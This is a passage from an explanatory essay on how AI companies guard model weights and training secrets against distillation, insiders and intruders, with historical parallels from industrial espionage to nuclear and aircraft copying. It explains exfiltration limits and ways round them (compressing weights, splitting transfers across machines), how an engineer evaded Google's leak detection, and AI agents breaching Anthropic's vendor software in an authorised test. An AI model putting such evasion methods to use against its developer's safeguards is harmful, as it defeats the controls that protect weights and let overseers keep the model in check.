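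The Entity List would probably not stop distillation either. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 for other reasons, and Zhipu still ran a large distillation campaign against Claude in the summer of 2026. A laboratory that already uses resellers to hide its identity has little reason to stop when a list forbids dealings with it.

Restrictions on computing power may have more effect than penalties for distillation itself. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, urged the White House to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Moonshot now expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That delay would be a much larger penalty than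 any the government has yet imposed for distillation.

### Who else distils?

In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models while developing their own (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). On 9 September it called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry was willing to discuss AI in a planned dialogue between the two governments.

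The ministry's comparison leaves out that Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an American company can usually distil them without a false account. In its statement, the ministry didn't answer the American complaint, which is largely about fraud and broken terms. But the ministry is right that distillation is common. Musk testified that AI companies generally distil one another, and Kratsios, who signed NSTM-4, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

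Sokhansanj has another objection to treating distillation as theft. The leading laboratories trained their models on other people's writing, used published research and open-source software, and still learn from their customers' data. If they also gained broad rights to stop others from learning from their models, a few companies would control more of the industry. This doesn't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names, but it is a good reason for laws to prohibit the false accounts, not learning from models. He would support stronger measures if government researchers found that distillation spreads dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and he wants them to test this before Congress creates new rights.

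## How do firms guard secrets against insiders and intruders?

A rival who distils a model gets only the answers its developer sells. The weights, training code and records of failed experiments stay inside the company, so getting them takes an insider with access or an intruder who can break in. Defences that rely on the enormous size of the weights file may do nothing to protect a training trick that someone might explain in a sentence.

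### Fewer people and smaller pieces

A company can divide a project so that few people see all of it. Suppose 500 employees can read a complete training recipe, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is:

1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.39

With 50 readers it would be about 5%. Real leaks aren't this random, since a spy will try to join the smaller group. But a smaller group is also easier to watch.

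Under a policy OpenAI calls "information tenting", staff developing o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space, the Financial Times reported in July 2025. OpenAI had also put some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and fitted fingerprint scanners to some rooms. These measures may well have kept the details of o1 inside the company, but DeepSeek still found a method of its own within months of the model's release.

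Someone still has to put the pieces together, as the Samsung case showed, and researchers who can't see each other's results will repeat each other's mistakes. This isolation probably harms training research more than chipmaking, because a change to the data can alter what works in reinforcement learning.

### A file too big to carry out

The weights are easier to defend. Most staff never need to copy them, so a company can require a second person to approve any access. Anthropic described such a rule, along with more than 100 other controls, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

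If a model's weights take up 3 terabytes, a thief could send them over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, which carries 125 megabytes a second, in less than seven hours. If the company limits the machine's outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes nearly a year. Customers needn't notice the limit. A token is about four bytes of text, so a machine writing 100 tokens a second for each of 250 customers sends only 100 kilobytes a second.

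A thief can shorten this time. Storing each weight less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the year to about three months. Someone who controlled 1,000 such machines could send a different part of the file from each and finish in around eight hours, so the company also has to monitor the total sent from all its machines. The limit doesn't protect a training recipe, because even tens of thousands of lines of code would get out in under a minute.

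Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment could copy them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping a protected area in the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. The processor sends a signed report of the software it is running to a separate server, which releases the decryption key only if it recognises the software. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

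Confidential computing is most useful when a developer runs its model in another company's data centre. Nvidia has offered it since its H100 generation of AI processors, and in June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for running language models this way. But a flaw in the approved software would still let an attacker in. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract keys from its protected area by tapping the memory connections with equipment costing less than $1,000.

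### RAND's five levels

How much protection a company needs depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sets out a scale of security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
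| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker budget assumed at each of RAND's security levels grows a hundredfold from level 2 to level 3 and again from level 4 to level 5. RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

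The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the scale directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These are targets, and the company doesn't say which level its security has reached. It also points out that one company's security achieves much less if its competitors don't match it.

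Anthropic has its own scale. It said in 2025 that its stricter standard should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, which puts the standard at about RAND's level 3. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties security to a model's abilities, without using RAND's numbers. These are all the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory that aims for level 3 would stop ten professionals with $1 million.

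### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The evidence about insiders is much better, because prosecutors had to explain in open court how Linwei Ding got past Google's defences. Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. By 2021 a recruiter was introducing him to Chinese companies. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer, according to The Wire China.

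That month Ding began copying text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs, and uploading them to his personal Google account. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files. He eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages, 2,425 of which prosecutors considered trade secrets. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes the chips work together, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

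Google had software to detect this, but a member of its security team explained at the trial that copying the text into Notes removed the author's identifier and the name of the original folder, which the software used to recognise confidential documents. The volume of records also made the copying harder to spot. Google's system logged about six million uploads and downloads a day, so Ding's 129 files were roughly 0.002% of one day's events. If the software had raised an alarm for one event in 10,000, investigators would have had about 600 alarms to check every day.

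Ding later left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. The Wire China reports that he got into MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme for start-ups. Prosecutors said he sent the programme a video of himself explaining Google's technology as his own product, and invented an email address for a Google vice-president who could recommend him. In a slide for its investors' day in November 2023, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

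Google had a chance to catch Ding early in December, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees. An investigator suspected that he might be planning to hire his colleagues away and called him by video in China, where it was 1 a.m. Ding denied looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without knowing about the other 14,000 pages.

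Ding had also given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office so that Ding seemed to be there. His laptop was connecting from China at the same time. Google had both records but didn't compare them. This may be the most useful detail of the case, since neither record was suspicious on its own.

Google learned of the theft because someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. Within an hour it cut off Ding's access to the intranet. The next morning he deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop, and half an hour later Google locked the machine remotely. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

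### Were Google's files secret?

Ding's lawyers argued that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep the documents secret, which the law requires. Over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in published patents. His lawyers also said he had never used, sold or passed on any of the files. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

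The prosecution's experts replied that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Both sides could be right, because a person with the files would avoid many mistakes but still have years of work to do, much as CXMT did with Samsung's recipe.

On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for less than three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The verdict suggests that a company doesn't easily lose legal protection for its secrets because of loose internal access. But loose access did make the theft easier. If Google had limited each system's documents to the few hundred engineers who worked on it, Ding would have had less to copy and Google would have had fewer people to monitor.

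MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn Ding's theft convictions or order a new trial, because he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. But on 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He said the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had made the uploads at issue between May 2022 and April 2023.

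The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, it went undetected for a year and a half, which should worry Google.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years. The Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years for photographing TSMC's files, but his photographs reached another company, whereas American prosecutors had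 no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets he stole to anyone.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against trade secret theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says Americans can no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The sanctions may do more to discourage others than Ding's sentence did, since a start-up programme that wants American investors now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

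### A recorder behind the television

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had put it there two days earlier.

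OpenAI continued its investigation. Prosecutors say that on 5 October Alfozan entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. He has pleaded not guilty, according to RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), and a judge has ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

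The recorder's contents were encrypted, so it is hard to know which conversations it captured. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But a recorder in that room could have picked up plans, product dates and the outline of a new training method. None of OpenAI's limits on outgoing data would have detected the recording. The charge is illegal interception of speech, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anything said in the room was a trade secret.

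Background checks before hiring might not have helped, because they can expose a false name, a hidden employer or large debts, but not what someone will decide to do later. Ding worked at Google for three years before he took his first file. Alfozan had been at OpenAI for 14 months when the recorder appeared. Companies that take insiders seriously therefore have to keep checking people they already trust, which staff may well resent. New cases are still emerging. In February 2026 the authorities arrested three engineers accused of taking trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending data to Iran, according to KTVU's *Three engineers charged with allegedly stealing Google trade secrets* (2026).

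### In through the sales software

The other October incident began as an authorised test. Anthropic invites outside researchers to look for weaknesses in its systems and report them. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, ran AI agents against the company under this arrangement. Cathedral says its agents found a way in within 12 hours, Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

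The agents got in through sales and administrative software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the intruders had seen some business contacts and basic account records but had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or the weights.

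Anthropic adds that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral's claim that it broke in within 12 hours can also be true if it counts only the route that worked. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It says it has no evidence that anyone else used the same weaknesses.

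Each company has an interest in its version of events. Cathedral sells security tools to the government and gains from an alarming result, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the Washington Post. He thought that the problem was real and common to most companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

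Anthropic says its strongest defences worked. A company can protect its model weights with two-person approval and a data limit, but its staff still have to talk to each other, and they do so in an ordinary chat program. Those messages may be worth stealing, as the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI showed. A laboratory could move these conversations onto isolated machines, but that would slow down every ordinary exchange between researchers.

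### Why California companies sue each other

Most people who leave an AI company with valuable knowledge have simply taken a better job, and in California their old employer can do little about it.

California law has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872. In many other places, a company can make an engineer promise not to join a competitor for a year and sue if the engineer does. TSMC sued its former executive Lo Wei-jen over such a promise. Since January 2024, even trying to enforce a non-compete that an employee signed in another state has been unlawful in California. Californian courts have also rejected the argument that a company can block an employee's move because a person in a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

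Without a non-compete to settle in advance where a researcher may work, the old employer has to rely on trade secret law. It must identify a secret and show that someone took it, used it, or threatens to. So when a researcher resigns, the company searches its logs for large downloads, and if it finds any, it has grounds to sue. The two sides then argue over what the researcher took.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get at xAI's secrets, including source code for its Grok models and knowledge of how it builds data centres. xAI had already sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. The judge in that case temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

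xAI's suit against OpenAI was harder to win. When deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a judge assumes that the facts in it are true and asks whether they would amount to misappropriation. Hiring someone who arrives with stolen files isn't enough. The judge dismissed xAI's first complaint in February 2026 and let the company rewrite it. In June she dismissed the new version too, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets.

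This is awkward for xAI because if OpenAI had used a stolen training method, the evidence would be in OpenAI's own code and messages. xAI would normally get to see those only after its complaint survived a motion to dismiss. The rule still seems right when a company has only lost staff, since otherwise any firm could search a rival's files by pointing to a departed engineer.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over consumer hardware, a field OpenAI entered in 2025 by buying a start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive. OpenAI says Apple has only itself to blame, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*. If OpenAI means that Apple guarded its information carelessly, its argument is close to the one that failed for Ding.

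Apple may find it easier than xAI to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Once OpenAI sells a device, Apple can buy one, take it apart and compare it with its own confidential designs. A training method leaves much less to compare, and a better score on a mathematics test could have many causes other than a stolen method. However, anything a buyer can see in an Apple product already on sale is no longer secret.

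### What people take in their heads

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his engineers about Google's internal document library and whether there were any confidentiality rules. Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. That is true of general skill but not of a specific secret.

That difference is very hard to enforce. Suppose a researcher remembers that seven out of ten ways of grading a model's work failed at her old laboratory. When a new colleague proposes one of the seven, she says she doubts it will work. She has copied nothing and left no trace in any log, but she has saved her new employer a month. Her old employer would have to learn of the conversation, show that the failed experiment was a trade secret, and persuade a court that she wasn't simply using her judgement.

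Some of what employees know loses its value when they change companies. A recruiter told Ding that one Chinese company had hesitated to hire him because Google builds most of its own systems, and someone used to them might not adapt elsewhere. This protects Google a little, though much less for ideas about training data than for skill with a chip used only in Google's data centres.

Where the law allows it, companies use non-competes to delay departing staff from joining rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its staff in Britain under non-competes of up to a year, and that it kept paying some of them during that time. British judges will enforce such terms if they last no longer than the business reasonably needs. If a training trick gives an advantage for six months, a researcher who knows it and spends 12 months at home can no longer bring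 that advantage to a rival, although her skill at running large experiments will have faded far less. In California, a company can offer the same money, but employees are free to resign and start a new job instead.

Papers reveal ideas just as departing staff do, and a company can delay publication anywhere. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. Delaying a paper costs less than paying a year's salary, but researchers build their careers on published work, so a laboratory that holds back too much gives its best people another reason to leave.

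## How well did secrecy hold for earlier technologies?

In 1718, Britain made it a crime to recruit its skilled workers for jobs abroad. Under the same Act, an artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his British property and nationality. Later laws also banned the export of many machines. In the twentieth century, governments tried to keep atomic bombs, aircraft and computers from their rivals. For most of these cases, historians know roughly what the owner protected, how it got out, how long the lead lasted and what the copier still lacked.

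### Spinning machines and false oaths

At first Parliament worried mainly about losing iron founders and watchmakers. There were few reliable textbooks, so the best way to steal a technique was to bribe a workman who knew it, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. The French government did this for decades. Its agent John Holker, born near Manchester, collected samples of English products and tools and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France, as ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts.

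Parliament responded with more laws. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes from the 1770s and 1780s that covered textile tools and machines, the metal trades, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. In 1799 Parliament also made it illegal to entice coal miners abroad.

In 1789, aged 21, Samuel Slater sailed for New York despite Britain's ban on skilled textile workers emigrating. He took no drawings or models, but he had served his apprenticeship under a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered machines had been spinning cotton at Cromford since 1771. A Rhode Island merchant, Moses Brown, already had imitations of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning yarn by water power at Pawtucket, ending a British lead over the United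 States of about 19 years.

Brown's useless machines were typical. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, on Grace's Guide, notes that foreigners who bought British machinery or learned its design often made little progress without experienced people. Even after Slater arrived, American mills had few toolmakers or trained workers, and they spun mostly coarse yarn for years.

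It is hard to tell how much of the 19 years was due to Britain's laws. Jeremy found in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that market forces and technical constraints also determined when entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted the new machines. Enforcement was weak. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*. Emigrants lied under oath about their trades. When customs officers in Boston asked the cutler Samuel Mearbeck how he had got out of England with his tools, he quoted a satirical poem that blames a false oath on whoever demands it.

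Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery exports until 1843. This made little sense, because the people who knew how to build the banned machines could now leave, and officials were licensing exports of machine tools that foreigners could use to make their own. Jeremy concluded that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity.

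### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied a modern version of Brown's problem. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of carbon dioxide laser in 1970, and other laboratories tried to build one. Collins found none that had succeeded using only written sources. Every team that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one, and some teams failed even with that help.

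Scientists sometimes withheld details from competitors, but often they didn't know which details mattered. For example, the wires between certain parts had to be very short, and a builder who happened to use short ones might never think to mention it. Collins later studied a Russian measurement of how little energy vibrating sapphire loses. Western groups couldn't match the result for about twenty years, until Russian and Scottish researchers worked side by side.

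MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons. If written information were enough, later countries should have built a bomb faster than the first. The United States took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942. Britain took nearly six, from its decision in January 1947 to its test in October 1952, though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because Britain also had far less money and had to build its own plants.

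Better evidence comes from Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in American warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s but kept few records of the process and lost most of the people who understood it. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. The material turned out to depend on an impurity in the original ingredients that the new plant was removing. Nobody had known the impurity was necessary, so even the original makers couldn't have written down everything the process required.

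The Nth Country Experiment suggests the opposite. After about three years, the inexperienced physicists at Livermore produced a plutonium bomb design that the laboratory's experts judged workable. But they never had to build it, and the laboratory supplied the results of experiments they wanted to run. Together with Fogbank, this suggests that tacit skill matters less for designing a weapon than for manufacturing one.

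### What spying saved the Soviet bomb project

The Manhattan Project tried to keep its work secret from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, the project succeeded against Germany and Japan. But Soviet intelligence first learned of the British and American plans in September 1941, before the project formally existed.

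Some of the secrecy around the atomic bomb project helped reveal it. The young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. The most valuable information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, who described the bomb's design in detail. Another physicist there, Theodore Hall, gave Moscow a separate account that helped confirm it, and neither man knew that the other was a spy.

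The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the Americans tested an almost identical one in July 1945. OSTI estimates that spying hastened the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months, so without it the American lead would have lasted more than five years. This estimate is a historian's judgement that nobody can test. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the claim that spies, and not Soviet physicists, were responsible for the bomb. Khariton had led the design work, so he had a reputation to defend, as did the former intelligence officers who credited the spies.

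Despite the intelligence, the physicists still had to do most of the work themselves. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, was one of the few allowed to see it. In meetings he suggested promising lines of research without revealing his sources, and his colleagues then did the research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and later the bomb project, suspected that some of the reports were a trap. In October 1941 Moscow received a British study concluding that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it, partly because of this suspicion and partly because the German army was approaching the city.

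Getting uranium was a bigger problem for the Soviet physicists than the bomb's design. According to the New York Review of Books, they lacked the heavy water for one kind of reactor and enough uranium for the other, which used graphite. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where its uranium would come from. That spring, Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is about as much time as the lower estimate for what all the spying saved.

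After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his country's first priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Germany's wartime project had employed perhaps 1,000. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, because the country had developed a strong school of nuclear physics before the war. In 1949 the Soviet Union still lacked a stockpile, while the United States had well over a hundred bombs.

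### Four bombers near Vladivostok

The Soviet Union would also need an aircraft to carry the bomb. During the war it asked the United States for 120 B-29s, the type of bomber later used to attack Hiroshima, but the Americans ignored the request. Then, in 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings around Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet government eventually let the crews go but kept the aircraft.

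In June 1945 Stalin gave the designer Andrei Tupolev two years to copy the B-29. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), his engineers took one aircraft apart, kept a second for reference and flew a third for tests. They measured, photographed and weighed every part, analysed its material, and sent it to a factory to be copied. About 900 factories and institutes took part and made 105,000 drawings.

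Stalin insisted on an exact copy, because a change to one part would force changes to others. Tupolev enforced this strictly, even when suppliers offered their own parts. He had been imprisoned for years on a false charge of selling a design to the Germans, and he feared Beria might treat any alteration as treason.

Some changes were unavoidable because American factories used aluminium sheet measured in inches, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric thicknesses. If an American part was one-sixteenth of an inch (1.59 millimetres) thick, for example, and the mills offered only 1.5 or 2 millimetres, the engineers could make the part 6% thinner or 26% heavier. They had to work out how strong it needed to be before choosing. They made such decisions throughout the aircraft and still kept its weight within 1% of the target.

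The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947 and was in large-scale service by 1949, five years after the B-29's first raid. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, so Tupolev could use a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's. The hardest part to copy was the system of early computers that aimed the guns by remote control, which needed components that no Soviet factory had made.

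The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or Los Angeles only on a one-way flight. It was also becoming outdated, since the jet-powered American B-47 first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4 did. But the project taught Soviet suppliers to make modern materials and electronics, which was probably worth more than the bomber.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have since become much harder to copy, for two reasons. First, a copier needs laboratories, factories and trained people able to use foreign knowledge ("absorptive capacity"), and for modern weapons these have become very specialised. Second, the knowledge is increasingly tacit and spread among thousands of people, so no single defector can carry it all. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000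 have worked on the newer F-35.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts might interfere with each other, the number of possible conflicts among n parts is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most parts are never near each other, so far fewer pairs interact, but the growth in pairs shows why assembling an aircraft can be harder than copying any one of its parts.

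The first case is HMS *Dreadnought*, which the British navy commissioned in 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and had two to three times their firepower. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early reports about the design, yet Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. The German steelmaker Krupp already made better armour than British firms, and German companies soon made turbines as good as Britain's. The German navy bought a British rangefinder, tested it against its own and found the two performed about equally. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets.

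Their second case is the Chinese J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth aircraft, and China had obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior in stealth, engines and probably software. China had spent about $22 billion in five years on an engine for its combat aircraft, and in 2015 one of the engines exploded on the ground for reasons its engineers couldn't explain.

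Mauro Gilli says in an interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that a slightly wrong cooling hole or the wrong water for rinsing a weld can ruin an engine or an aircraft. Stolen drawings may omit such details or be out of date.

Copying saved China some money, but not a great deal. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20%, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. They also note that the United States itself would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since much of that money would have gone on factories and tools.

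One objection is that the comparison is unfair. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, which Germany could also get. It adds that export controls and intellectual property law may also have held China back, and that governments need such controls because complexity alone doesn't stop copying. If so, complexity can't explain all of the J-20's delay. Two cases are also too few to establish a trend over a century, and the Tu-4 doesn't fit it well. The Soviet Union took two years to build it by copying the B-29, one of the most complex machines of its time.

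Political scientists have objected that a determined government will find a way. Mauro Gilli replies that some skills take decades to learn however much a country wants them. But the evidence on China is now seven years old, and the country's aircraft industry has advanced a good deal since. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* takes Pakistan's reported success against Indian aircraft in 2025 as a sign that China has caught up with the West or even passed it. Pakistan was flying Chinese J-10s, which aren't stealth aircraft, so this doesn't show how the J-20 compares with the F-22. It suggests, though, that a country can become a serious military rival without matching the best American design.

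### Centrifuges with and without a thief

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors and some bombs by spinning it at high speed. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviets captured at the end of World War II, worked on the basic modern design in the Soviet Union until they let him leave in 1956. He then rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and his results appeared in open reports before Western governments decided to keep the technology secret.

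Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole his knowledge of uranium centrifuges from Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German centrifuge company. He started working for one of its subcontractors in Amsterdam in 1972, saw secret designs, learned who supplied the parts, and left for Pakistan at the end of 1975. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the early to mid-1980s, roughly ten years after Urenco's first plants. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how such trade lets developing countries supply one another after the first theft from a company or government.

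Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, thinks that most countries wouldn't have needed Khan's help to build centrifuges, which suggests that better security at Urenco would not have stopped the spread. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and, according to MIT Nuclear Science and Engineering's *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports. He says access to technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary engineering had improved almost everywhere while the centrifuge design had hardly changed.

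Formerly secret American and British government studies support the same view, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. Kemp's conclusion is about the basic centrifuge of the 1960s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's machines became about 100 times as powerful between the early models and 2004, so a company using the old design today would go bankrupt. A government that only wants a bomb can still use the old design, because it can run more machines and ignore the cost.

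Libya, by contrast, bought designs and parts from Khan's network but had too few engineers and factories to use them. It had produced no enriched uranium when it gave up the programme in 2003. Theft probably saved Pakistan several years, but it couldn't make up for Libya's lack of industry, and many other countries succeeded without it.

If Kemp is right, governments should put less effort into restricting technology and more into addressing the reasons countries want nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins calls Kemp's article well researched but doubts it will end an argument that has divided American experts since 1945.

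### Why Soviet computers stayed behind

Soviet engineers designed good computers in the 1950s and 1960s, but factories made few of each, and programs written for one model often wouldn't run on another. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers that could all run the same software. At the end of 1969, the Soviet government and its East European allies committed to copying it. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet machines, opposed the plan.

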